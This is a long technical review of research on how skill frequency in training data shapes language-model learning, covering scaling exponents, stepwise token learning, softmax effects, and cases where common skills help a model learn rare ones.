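Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the frequencies of skills have little influence on the scaling exponents of today's language models. They attribute the way loss falls over training time to softmax, the function that converts a network's raw outputs into probabilities. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, as it is when only a few next words are plausible, the gradients shrink as the model's prediction approaches it. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning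 Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives an exponent of 1/3 from this effect without assuming a power law in the data. In support, Liu and Gore cite estimates of 0.28 and 0.37 for the data exponent of Chinchilla, a family of language models trained to study scaling. They hypothesize that changing the data mainly changes the constant in front of the power law, but say this needs further testing.

Skills with a = 1.5 would also produce an exponent of 1/3, so measuring that exponent is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Changing how unevenly the skills are distributed would help, because only the long-tail explanation predicts that the exponent would then change. The loss on individual tokens is also useful evidence. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked it in language models with up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical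 token dropped within a limited stretch of training, and the spread of these learning times was enough to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell.

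## Do real language models learn in this way?

The mechanism described so far explains fairly well how networks learn artificial skills such as parity. Evidence from trained language models supports part of it. These models do worse on things that are rare in their training data, and their smooth average loss is made up of many separate drops on individual tokens. But a model may also fail on a rare item because the item is difficult, and at least three other mechanisms can affect how fast the average loss falls.

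### Does frequency predict performance?

Facts offer the simplest test, because researchers can search the training data for them. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) took questions from datasets such as TriviaQA and counted the training documents that mentioned the same entities as each question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. The pattern held across several training sets and model sizes, including models with 176 billion parameters. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with little support in the data. Letting a model consult retrieved documents made it less dependent on what it had seen in training.

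Udandarao and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for images in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They estimated how often concepts appeared in collections of captioned images, the largest with about 400 million. They then measured how well models handled the same concepts zero-shot, meaning without training specific to the task, in 17 image-classification datasets and other tests. Steady gains required exponentially more data. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a bird species raised accuracy by five points, raising it another five would take a total of 10,000 examples.

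On the logistic curve, performance on a single skill should stay near chance until the skill is common enough, then rise over a limited range of frequencies. But average performance over many concepts can rise gradually if some concepts need more examples than others. If their thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in frequency takes the same number of concepts past their thresholds.

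*NanoKnow* (2026) confirms the pattern for facts in nanochat, a small language model with public training data. When more than 50 training documents supported the answer to a question, nanochat answered from memory more than twice as accurately as when only one to five did. Most questions in both test sets had 20 or fewer supporting documents.

*LMEnt* (2025) measures frequency more precisely by counting mentions of entities instead of matching strings, and follows which facts a model learns and forgets during training. The model's acquisition of facts did not track the learning rate, which declined over the run. This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which each step's progress is proportional to the learning rate. *LMEnt* also cites earlier findings that recall develops differently for different relations and types of entity, so frequency is unlikely to be the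 whole explanation.

Model size also matters, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines it with topic frequency in a single formula for factual recall. In the Quantization Model, size and data separately limit how many skills a model learns, so a larger model would not help with a fact when data is the limit. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice, so more of one can partly make up for less of the other. The advantage of larger models on rare facts is consistent with this.

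### Rare or merely difficult?

A correlation between frequency and accuracy does not show that rarity causes the errors. A question about an obscure treaty may require a finer distinction than one about a capital city, so a model could get it wrong even if it had seen the answer often. *NanoKnow* found that accuracy rose with answer frequency even when nanochat was given external evidence to read. Either the questions with rare answers were harder, or the model was worse at reading about unfamiliar things.

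A model may also have learned a fact that it gets wrong when asked. *Predictable Confabulations* describes work by Yin and colleagues on "knowledge overshadowing", in which common knowledge suppresses retrieval of a related but rarer fact.

In ordinary text, rarity and difficulty tend to occur together. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang and colleagues estimated when a model learned each of a large set of tokens. It learned rare tokens later than common ones, but it also learned tokens later when it needed more preceding text to predict them. It learned code and explicit reasoning later than books and web pages. Difficulty alone can produce such an order. When the researchers trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common, it learned the shortest first and the longest last.

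To isolate the effect of frequency, an experiment has to change it while keeping the task the same. In another experiment on artificial data, Wang and colleagues interrupted training and shifted ten percentage points of the sampling probability to a target group of examples. The model then reached the target performance 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner, and the gain was largest when the change came late in training. Kandpal and colleagues also report that the relationship between document counts and accuracy is causal as well as correlational.

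In board games, by contrast, the common positions are the difficult ones. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of board positions followed a power law with an exponent between about 0.8 and 1.0. The most common positions come early in the game and have the most possible continuations, so a conventional solver for Connect Four needed far more time for them than for the rare ones. The networks still evaluated the common positions more accurately, so frequency outweighed difficulty. However, the error rose gradually as positions became rarer, without the sudden step that the Quantization Model predicts.

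### Does the smooth loss hide separate steps?

Michaud and colleagues looked for separate steps in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. They measured the loss of seven models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings, on about 10 million test tokens. The average loss of the six smallest models fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit the curve.

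In sparse parity, a network either solves a task or guesses, so losses on individual examples cluster around two values. Pythia's losses were instead spread over a wide range. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits. A loss of 5 bits means the model gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 32, and 10 bits means about 1 in 1,000.

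The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, as expected if predicting them required a single skill. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes, and they call these polygenic. This distinction makes the hypothesis compatible with both patterns but also hard to refute, because the sum of many small steps looks like smooth improvement. Even the sharp drops might be noise, since there was only one training run for each model size.

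They estimated skill frequencies by automatically grouping tokens by gradient, and these groups also give some idea of what the skills might be. When they asked for 400 groups, many, but not all, made sense. One group contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. Most other groups contained a single repeated token, usually predictable for the same reason each time.

But the method reveals little about rare skills. Michaud and colleagues applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, and only to tokens to which that model gave a probability above 90%, so the model had already learned whatever those tokens required. A skill needed for fewer than one in 10,000 of these tokens would probably not appear in a sample of 10,000. They also produced similar-looking frequency curves in a noisy, high-dimensional toy simulation, which weakens the evidence for a power law.

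Wang and colleagues had finer measurements, because they followed individual tokens through training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each test token:

loss at step t ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(r × (t − T))]

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, Δ is the size of the drop, r is its steepness and T is the step at its midpoint, which Wang and colleagues call the learning time. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the measured average loss. They then reconstructed the fall in average loss from the learning times alone, using the same curve for every token and varying only the learning time. The reconstruction also worked for a much smaller model with different mixtures of data and different tokenizers, accounting for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation.

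In repeated runs, the loss on the same tokens also dropped at similar times, so random noise is unlikely to explain the drops. But the method fits one main drop to each token and would assign a midpoint even to a gradual decline. It therefore shows that improvement on a token is concentrated in time, but not that each token depends on one discrete skill.

Minniti and colleagues show that the loss on a single example can fall in several steps. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which combined its own parity with a second parity shared by all the tasks. On one such task, the loss dropped to an intermediate level when the network learned the task's own parity, then dropped again when it learned the shared one. Polygenic tokens might behave the same way. In a simpler experiment with 64 separate parity tasks, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median fall on a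 single task.

They then tried to recover such units from a three-layer transformer that had learned from 300 examples to write numbers in words. A simplified model built from 13 candidate units had 35.7% of the transformer's parameters and matched 84.7% of its predictions. In a finer breakdown into 22 units, the units that the transformer learned later tended to be needed less often. However, writing numbers in words follows a short, known procedure. Minniti and colleagues have not tried the method on natural language, and they consider it unclear whether complex skills are also learned in single steps.

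### Skills that wait for one another

Liu and colleagues observed what they call the domino effect, in which a rare skill begins to improve rapidly only after the network has finished learning a more common one. In the simple account, by contrast, every skill improves from the first step, independently of the others.

The effect is strongest when the optimizer uses only the sign of each component of the gradient. Early in training, a common skill's gradient is much larger than a rare skill's, so their sum has the same sign as the common skill's gradient for almost every parameter. The rare skill therefore has almost no effect on the update until the common skill's gradient shrinks. Adam, the optimizer in most of the experiments above, partly behaves this way.

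Let u_i be the fraction of skill i that the network has yet to learn. With plain gradient descent, u_i shrinks at a speed proportional to p_i·u_i. Liu and colleagues divide this quantity by its total over all skills:

speed of skill i = η × p_i·u_i / (p_1·u_1 + p_2·u_2 + … + p_d·u_d + N_0)

The constant N_0 represents progress lost to noise and similar effects. At first the common skills dominate the denominator, and the network makes little progress on the rare skill. As the network finishes learning the common skills, the denominator shrinks and it learns the rare skill faster. If every skill is much rarer than the one before it and N_0 is zero, the network learns the skills one at a time and spends the same time on each.

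The n-th skill is then complete after a time proportional to n instead of n^a. At a = 1.4, the hundredth skill takes 100 times as long as the first, compared with about 630 times under the 1/p rule. Since the number of learned skills grows in proportion to t, the excess loss falls as

t^(−(a−1)) instead of t^(−(a−1)/a)

which at a = 1.4 means an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.29. Rare skills still account for the slow end of training in this model, but they arrive much sooner.

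Measurements do not clearly favour either prediction. In multitask sparse parity, the best-performing settings of Adam gave exponents between (a−1)/a and a−1. For the Chinchilla language models, the exponent for parameters is about 0.34, so the exponent for data would be 0.25 under the independent account and 0.34 under the domino account. The two published estimates of the data exponent are 0.28, which lies between these predictions, and 0.37, which is above both.

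The shape of the drops in loss may also distinguish the two accounts. If skills are independent, a rare skill should have a longer plateau and a slower drop, whereas in the domino model every drop takes equally long. Wang and colleagues found that early and late drops had very similar shapes, which at face value favours the domino model. However, they averaged over groups of tokens rather than measuring individual skills.

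A direct test would be to replace the examples of common skills in the training data with uninformative ones, so that the rare skill keeps the same frequency. If the skills are independent, the rare one should take as long to learn as before. If the common skills were delaying it, the model should start learning it almost at once.

### Features that share dimensions

Overlap between features could weaken the tendency to learn common features before rare ones, as it did in the toy network of Chen and colleagues. When each of the 1,024 features had its own dimension, the network had learned roughly the 400 most common ones by a certain point in training and had hardly begun on the others. At the same point, a network with fewer dimensions had partly learned all 1,024. Each of its adjustable parameters received signals from both common and rare features, so learning a feature did not depend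 on accumulating signal from that feature alone.

The loss fell faster, roughly as 1/t, only for a time. The smaller network could not represent every feature exactly, so its loss eventually levelled off. Chen and colleagues cannot yet explain why the exponent is close to 1. They also set the overlaps at random and kept them fixed, whereas a language model learns how to arrange its features.

If this mechanism dominated in language models, the loss on rare and common tokens would fall together. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, models learned rare tokens later, and the Chinchilla exponents are far below 1. Both findings are evidence against the mechanism dominating, though overlap might still help language models with rare skills to a lesser degree.

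### A slow loss without rare skills

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* attributes the slow fall in loss to softmax rather than rare skills. Softmax exponentiates a model's raw outputs, called logits, and rescales the results to add up to one. The model needs large differences between its logits to give one token almost all the probability.

Let β measure the spread of the logits. When the target probabilities are sharply peaked and β is large but still well below its final value, the excess loss is approximately proportional to 1/β and its slope to 1/β². The larger the spread, the weaker the push to increase it. Gradient descent gives

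dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ t^(1/3) and excess loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

The prediction matched the Pythia models well. After the researchers subtracted a fitted constant from each loss curve, the curves for different model sizes coincided and fell with exponents close to 1/3. OLMo, another family of language models, gave similar results.

The value of such an exponent depends on the constant. An early study of scaling laws implicitly assumed that the loss could eventually reach zero and obtained an exponent of 0.095 for data, while the Chinchilla study allowed for a constant remaining loss and obtained 0.28. The explanation is also incomplete, because the spread of Pythia's logits grew roughly as t^(1/3) at first but then stopped growing while the loss kept falling. The researchers suggest that the parameters were then changing direction instead of growing, which their equations do not cover.

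This explanation is compatible with separate drops in loss on individual tokens. If two answers to an input are nearly tied, the model remains uncertain until β is large enough to separate them, and then the loss on that input falls. The average loss over many inputs is smooth because the answers are closer for some inputs than for others. The order of learning would then depend on how close the best answers are, so comparing tokens that differ in frequency but whose best answers are equally close would help to distinguish the two accounts.

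Another test would keep the skills unevenly distributed but make the correct answers less certain. In the toy model behind the one-third law, flatter target probabilities made the loss fall almost exponentially. Under the rare-skill account, the loss would still follow a power law.

The table compares the exponents with which the loss should fall over training time.

| Explanation | a = 1.1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
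|---|---|---|---|
| Independent skills, learning time proportional to 1/p | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Skills learned strictly in turn | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Overlapping features | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Softmax with peaked targets | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When skill frequencies are close to Zipf's law, the scaling exponent is nearly the same whether skills are learned independently or only after others. The estimates of a for language, 1.08 and 1.24, give exponents of about 0.07 and 0.19 for independent skills, which are lower than the Chinchilla exponents. But the second estimate of a is uncertain by at least 0.2, which is enough to close the gap. The mechanisms could also operate together, since a language model combines unevenly distributed skills, an optimizer like Adam, overlapping features and a softmax output.

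### When frequency and importance differ

The training loss weights a skill by how often it occurs, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Neumann and Gros found an example in Oware, a board game in which players capture pieces until few remain. Larger AlphaZero networks played better up to a certain size, beyond which they played worse.

The structure of the game is a likely explanation. Because the board empties, many different games end in the same few positions, which become unusually common. None of the most frequent positions came from late in the game, but beyond about rank 100 in frequency, more than 80% did. Small networks evaluated the early positions well and the late ones badly, while the largest networks did better on the late positions but worse on the early ones.

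Openings matter a great deal in Oware, whereas near the end a player can usually find the right move by searching the few remaining possibilities. The largest networks had therefore become more accurate on late positions, where accuracy was least useful. As one of these networks trained, its average loss fell, but its loss on early positions fell at first and later rose.

Neumann and Gros suspect that self-play contributes to the forgetting. The value of an early position changes as the players improve, but the value of a position near the end is almost fixed, so the network has more to relearn about openings. They used board positions as stand-ins for skills and left out positions that occurred only once, which were the majority. A language model predicts fixed text, so its targets do not shift in this way, but its training loss also gives a rare skill little weight, even if the skill is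 important.

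## Can learning common skills help a model learn rare ones?

If every training example needs only one skill, examples of common skills don't help a model learn rare ones. Uniform sampling should then be best for teaching a model every skill. Among 120 skills with a = 1.5, the rarest is sampled about 27 times less often than under uniform sampling, so by the 1/p rule it takes about 27 times as long to learn. Wang and colleagues describe the natural response as balancing the data so that rare topics get more attention.

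In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on a power-law distribution of skills did better on problems that combine several skills than networks trained on a uniform one, even when the test gave all skills equal weight. Their explanation is that a network learns little about a rare skill from a problem until it has learned the other skills in that problem.

### A task with hidden signs

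Wang and colleagues studied this mathematically using a simple compositional task. The task has d skills, each with a hidden sign of +1 or −1. A problem consists of k skills drawn independently from the training distribution, and its answer is the product of their signs. The learner sees which skills were drawn and the answer, but not the individual signs.

Suppose k is 4 and the answer is −1. A learner that knows none of the four signs can conclude nothing about any one of them. If it knows that three of them are +1, −1 and −1, whose product is +1, it can infer that the fourth is −1.

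The data contain plenty of information. Each problem is an equation with d unknowns, so a computer can solve many of them together by ordinary elimination. For 120 skills and k = 4, a few hundred uniformly drawn problems would usually be enough to find the signs. When k is even, reversing all the signs leaves every answer the same, so a learner can only find the signs up to that reversal. In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a small number of examples determines the solution to a parity task, but finding it under uniform sampling is computationally hard for methods like gradient descent.

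### Why uniform sampling gives almost no signal

Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound for learners that use the answers only to measure their correlation with functions of the input. Gradient descent on squared error, with fresh examples at each step, is one such learner.

The proof compares possible lists of signs. Let the overlap of two lists be the number of skills on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by d. Under uniform sampling, the correlation between the answers that the two lists give is

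(overlap)^k

If two lists for 120 skills match on 65 signs and differ on 55, their overlap is 10/120. At k = 4, the answers they produce have a correlation of about 0.00005. A random list typically has an overlap of about 1/√d with the correct one, so the correlation is about d^(−k/2). Exponentially many lists are almost uncorrelated with one another, so testing one gives almost no information about the rest.

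To detect such weak correlations, the learner needs at least about d^(k/2) examples, unless it makes an enormous number of measurements. This estimate uses the rule of thumb that an average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n. For d = 120 skills, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 14,400 examples at k = 4 and about 207 million at k = 8.

### How common skills strengthen the signal for rare ones

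For the power law, Wang and colleagues analysed a learner that has one adjustable number w_i for each skill and predicts the answer by multiplying the numbers of the k skills in the problem. Let c_i be the correct sign of skill i, and define

A = p_1·w_1·c_1 + p_2·w_2·c_2 + … + p_d·w_d·c_d

B = p_1·w_1² + p_2·w_2² + … + p_d·w_d²

A measures how well the learner's numbers agree with the correct signs, weighted by training frequency. It is near 0 at a random start and equals 1 when every sign is right. B measures how large the numbers are. The average loss is ½(B^k − 2A^k + 1), and one step of gradient descent changes w_j by

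ηk·p_j × (A^(k−1)·c_j − B^(k−1)·w_j)

The first term in the brackets pushes w_j towards its correct sign, and the second pulls it back towards zero. The push depends on the skill's own frequency and on A^(k−1), which reflects how well the learner handles the other k − 1 skills in the problem.

If the numbers start at random values of typical size r, then A starts at about r√S, where

S = p_1² + p_2² + … + p_d²

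is the chance that two random draws give the same skill. Under uniform sampling S is 1/d, so it shrinks as the list of skills grows. Under a power law with a above 1, the few most common skills keep S above a fixed value however long the list is. For 120 skills, S is 0.008 under uniform sampling and 0.20 at a = 1.5. A therefore starts about 5 times larger under the power law, and at k = 4 its cube is about 120 times larger. Even the rarest skill, which comes up 27 times less often than under uniform sampling, gets an initial push about 4.5 times as strong.

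The numbers for the most common skills then change fastest, because their p_j is largest. This raises A, which strengthens the push on every other skill. Once the learner has mastered the 20 most common skills, which account for 89% of the draws, A is about 0.89 and its cube is about 0.70. If r is 0.1, the cube started at about 0.00009, so the push on a rare skill is now more than 7,000 times stronger, even though the learner has made almost no progress on that skill.

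When A and B are both close to 1, the change in w_j is ηk·p_j × (c_j − w_j). This is the equation for learning a skill in isolation, where k·p_j is the average number of times the skill appears in a problem. From then on, rare skills follow the 1/p rule.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long each phase lasts. While A is small, it grows at a rate of about ηkS·A^(k−1). For k above 2, the learner therefore leaves the flat start after about

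1 / (η·k·(k−2)·r^(k−2)·S^(k/2))

steps. Since S is 1/d under uniform sampling, this time grows as d^(k/2), the same power of d as in the lower bound. The table shows the result for 120 skills with k = 4, η = 0.1 and r = 0.1, if the learner could follow the exact average gradient.

| Phase | Uniform sampling | Power law, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the flat start | 1,800,000 steps | 3,000 steps |
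| From there until the rarest skill is 95% learned | 900 steps | 24,000 steps |

The power law makes the last phase 27 times longer, but it shortens the first phase 600-fold. Using the same learning rate for both distributions favours the power law, because training on uniform data remains stable at a much higher rate. If each distribution were trained at its highest stable rate, the power law would be only about twice as fast overall at k = 4, but still about 500 times as fast at k = 6.

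### The theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues proved that under a power law with exponent a above 1, the learner finds all the signs in about d^a steps and with about d^(2a) examples, ignoring logarithms, the learning rate and the required accuracy. The rarest skill determines both powers. Its frequency is roughly d^(−a), so the learner needs about d^a steps by the 1/p rule, and each batch needs about d^a examples to give a reliable gradient for that skill.

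The number of skills per problem, k, does not appear in either power, but each additional skill still multiplies the required number of examples by some constant. In the bound for uniform sampling, each additional skill multiplies it by √d, which is far more when d is large. The table shows how the required number of examples grows when the number of skills, d, doubles.

| Skills per problem, k | Uniform sampling (lower bound) | a = 1.1 | a = 1.5 |
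|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times | 4.6 times | 8 times |
| 8 | 16 times | 4.6 times | 8 times |
| 12 | 64 times | 4.6 times | 8 times |

The theorem guarantees an advantage only when k, the number of skills per problem, is greater than about 4a, or about six when a = 1.5. It also assumes that k is an even constant and that the starting numbers are small.

The theory's most restrictive assumption is that the learner already has the form of the target. The learner multiplies one number per skill, exactly as the task does, and only has to find the numbers. A transformer would also have to discover that it should multiply. The proof that a power law helps therefore covers only a learner designed for the task. The lower bound showing that uniform sampling is bad is much more general, since it covers any model trained by gradient descent on a squared error.

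Research on parity had already shown that uneven data can help learning. Suppose the answer is the product of three particular bits out of many, each +1 or −1. If both values are equally likely, no single bit correlates with the answer. If every bit is +1 three quarters of the time, its average is 0.5. Each bit in the product then has a correlation of 0.5² = 0.25 with the answer, while any other bit has a correlation of 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. Medvedev and colleagues point out that a learner can use this difference to find the relevant bits, and then also do well on data where both values are equally likely.

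The training data must still cover the cases in the test. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) reports that strongly biased bits reveal which positions matter, but that fully connected networks trained only on such data still make errors on uniform inputs. Uniform inputs typically have about as many −1s as +1s, and such inputs hardly ever occur in the biased data. A power law over skills partly avoids this problem because every skill keeps some probability of appearing.

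### The three stages in a transformer

Wang and colleagues looked for the same process in a small transformer that learned to compose four rearrangements of five objects. They sorted the 120 possible rearrangements into fifths by frequency and measured the transformer's performance on each fifth. Training went through three stages.

In the first, the loss hardly moved. The researchers plotted the loss along the two main directions in which the parameters changed during training. The starting region sloped visibly downward with the power law, but with uniform sampling it was nearly flat and the network never left it. A plot of two directions shows little of a space with millions of them, so this illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

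The second stage began when the network started solving problems made up only of rearrangements from the most common fifth. The researchers then took problems containing one rearrangement from the rarest fifth and varied the other three. The gradient was much larger when the other three came from the most common fifth than from the middle fifths. This is more direct evidence, because the theory predicts that a rare skill gives a stronger signal when it appears among skills the network has already learned.

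In the third stage, the network had some ability on every rearrangement. Learning the common ones first had made the rare ones learnable, but the network's loss on the rarest two fifths still fell slowly because they seldom came up in training.

In the domino model, by contrast, common skills delay the learning of rare ones. Removing the common skills from the data would therefore make the rare ones faster to learn in that model, but slower to learn here.

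### Results on four tasks

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 600 million parameters to calculate expressions such as 7 + 12 × 3 − 40 × 2 without intermediate steps. Each expression had four operations and used whole numbers from 1 to 50. In one version of the training data, all numbers were equally common. In the other, their frequencies followed a power law with a = 1, assigned in random order so that small numbers were not systematically more common. After 10,000 training steps of 1,024 examples each, they tested both models on 100,000 expressions with uniformly drawn numbers. Averaged over four runs, the model trained on power-law data got about 82% right and the one trained on uniform data about 64%. This shows that the power law led to faster learning, but the model trained on uniform data might have caught up with more training.

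The difference was greater for rearrangements. With a = 1.5 and a random order of frequency, the transformer learned to compose four of them almost perfectly, but with uniform sampling it did not learn the task at all in 200,000 steps. Earlier research had found this task very hard to learn from uniform data without intermediate steps or a gradual increase in difficulty.

The third task used multi-hop questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", which require following several relations in turn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) had measured how much data such questions require when every relation is equally common. They invented 500 people connected by 20 relations and trained small language models on all the individual facts and a sample of the questions. For questions with two relations, 20,000 examples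 were enough. The models needed about 10 times as many for three relations and 100 times as many for four.

Yao and colleagues then tested whether this was because the model had to combine more facts or because there were more possible combinations of relations. They used the same first two relations in every four-relation question, which reduced the number of combinations but not the number of facts to combine. The model now learned from the original 20,000 examples. The number of combinations was therefore the main obstacle, as the lower bound for uniform sampling would suggest.

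Restricting the relations also made the test easier, whereas Wang and colleagues changed only the training distribution. They used 20 relations, either 20 or 50 people, and either three or four relations per question. In all four settings, the model learned faster when the relations' frequencies followed a power law with a = 1 than when the relations were equally common.

Finally, they generated school mathematics problems in which short sentences describe quantities and how they depend on one another. Each problem required two to eight operations, and they treated the numbers in the problems as the skills. A model with 124 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens, again learned faster when the numbers followed a power law with a = 1. This held for both ordinary arithmetic and arithmetic modulo 211, which keeps only the remainder after division by 211.

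None of these experiments meets the conditions under which the theorem guarantees an advantage. Three used a = 1, but the theorem requires a above 1. The rearrangement task used a = 1.5 with four skills per problem, but the guarantee requires more than six. The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so the results don't contradict it, but the evidence for an advantage on these tasks comes from the experiments alone. Wang and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on how uneven the distribution is, which skills are common and how finely their frequencies differ.

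The rare skills in these experiments were not very rare, as the table shows.

| Task | Number of skills | Exponent a | Rarest skill: share of draws | Share under uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | 20 relations | 1 | 1.4% | 5% |
| Arithmetic | 50 numbers | 1 | 0.44% | 2% |
| School mathematics, modulo 211 | 211 numbers | 1 | 0.08% | 0.47% |
| Rearrangements | 120 rearrangements | 1.5 | 0.03% | 0.83% |

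Even the rarest rearrangement came up about 64,000 times during training. The experiments therefore show that common skills can help a model learn less common ones, but they don't show what happens with skills that appear only a few times.

### Help through shared machinery

In Wang and colleagues' theory, common skills help because they occur in the same problems as rare ones. Learning common skills can also help by building a part of the network that rare skills need. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this with biographies of fictional people, in which no fact could be derived from another. For a while, the models had learned only which birthplaces or employers were common overall, and their performance did not improve. Then they began to learn facts about individuals.

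During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns that connect a person's name to the facts about that person. To test whether this explained the delay, the researchers gave an untrained model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

A network can develop these patterns from data about any people, including the most common ones. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau became shorter. It was shortest with an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8. A more uneven distribution made it longer again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people. After the plateau, the model learned facts about the rarest people more slowly than it would have with uniform data. This is the same trade-off as in Wang and colleagues' tasks, although the facts here did not have to be combined.

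*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) also provides some evidence from natural text that a model can learn something rare from something more common. It examines a rare English construction in which a singular article goes with a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". Language models could judge new instances of it even when the researchers had removed every example from the training text. Also removing certain related, more common constructions harmed the models' judgements much more than removing an equal amount of other text. The paper does not test whether a power-law distribution is better than a balanced one.

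Such transfer has limits. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on individual facts about 100,000 fictional people, such as their birthdays and closest friends. For one group of people, the training text also included statements combining two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about part of this group. On two-step questions about the rest of the group, the best of nine training formats gave 76% accuracy. For people outside the group, accuracy never exceeded 2%, even when the models could recall the individual facts well.

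So the models had not learned a general method for combining facts that they could apply to anyone. In the tasks of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, even the rarest skill sometimes appears in a problem alongside other skills. This matters for their learner because, under the gradient formula, if p_j is zero, the push on skill j remains zero however well the learner knows the other skills.

### Natural data and written reasoning

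Wang and colleagues have not tested their result on natural training data, but they suggest doing so in future work. This would be difficult because researchers cannot separately control how often each skill appears in ordinary text. Natural text is already uneven, so the practical question is whether balancing it would do harm. The answer may depend on how often its examples require several skills at once.

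It is also unclear how far the result applies to models that write out their reasoning. If a model writes down each intermediate result, a step may need only one skill. The factor A^(k−1) then equals 1 from the start, and uniform sampling should be better for rare skills. The school mathematics problems came with worked solutions, yet the power law still helped, possibly because each written step combined two numbers.

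In that experiment, the model learned from solutions that the researchers supplied. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own reasoning and receives a reward when the final answer is right. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) finds that a model trained this way can learn only if its data includes simple examples. But simple problems aren't necessarily common, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether a power-law distribution of skills would help in this kind of training.

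## What changes when the distribution of skills is made more uneven?

The best exponent a depends on the task and the test. If every example needs one skill and the test counts all skills equally, a = 0 works best for a long training run. If problems combine several skills, an exponent of 1 or more may work far better.

### Independent skills and a uniform test

A model learns all d skills soonest under uniform sampling, because any other distribution gives the rarest skill a frequency below 1/d, and by the 1/p rule that skill then takes longer to learn.

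It may still be behind early on. The table applies the single-skill logistic curve, with the same settings as before (η = 0.1 and a starting strength of 0.1%), to 120 equally hard skills that don't affect one another.

| Exponent a | Step at which the commonest skill reaches 95% | Step at which the rarest skill reaches 95% | Skills at 50% or more after 2,400 steps | Skills at 50% or more after 5,900 steps |
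|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,900 | 5,900 | 0 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 11,100 | 11 | 69 |
| 1 | 264 | 31,700 | 12 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 157,000 | 9 | 17 |

After 2,400 steps, uniform training has brought every skill to only about 5% and would look like a failure, while training at a = 1 has brought 12 skills at least halfway. By step 5,900, uniform training is ahead. With a = 1.5, only the 13 most common skills get more practice than under uniform sampling.

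The early lead comes from the plateau in the logistic curve. On the simple exponential curve, each further example of a skill helps less than the one before, so uniform sampling is ahead at every step because an uneven distribution gives more examples to skills that have already had the most practice. Requiring a minimum number of examples favors the uneven distribution early on. Suppose a skill needs 800 examples, as in sparse parity, and training stops after 10,000. If the examples are spread evenly over 120 skills, each skill gets about 83 and the network learns nothing. The same 10,000 examples would be enough for 12 skills.

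### When the test is uneven too

Most users ask for some skills more often than others, and a test may reflect this. For the next few paragraphs, let p_i be the frequency of skill i in the test and q_i its frequency in training. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that matching q_i to p_i is rarely the best choice.

Suppose the error on a skill falls as a power β of the number of examples of that skill. With N training examples in all, the test error is, apart from a constant factor,

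p_1/(q_1·N)^β + p_2/(q_2·N)^β + … + p_d/(q_d·N)^β

A little more practice on skill i lowers this sum at a rate proportional to

p_i / q_i^(1+β)

If the rate were higher for one skill than for another, moving some practice to the first would reduce the error. At the best distribution the rates are therefore equal, which gives

q_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β))

Since 1/(1+β) is less than 1, the best training distribution is flatter than the test distribution. The paper's example is an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history, which the student finds equally hard. With β = 1, the best split of study time is proportional to the square roots of 90 and 10, a ratio of 3 to 1. A student who spends 75% of the time on European history makes 20% fewer errors than one who spends 90% on it. With β = 0.5, the best split is 81% to 19% and the gain is smaller.

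If the test follows a power law with exponent a, the best training distribution is a power law with exponent a/(1+β). When a = 1.5 and β = 1, the best exponent is 0.75. With 120 skills, training on the test distribution and training uniformly then happen to give the same test error, and the best distribution, which lies between them, reaches that error with a third of the examples.

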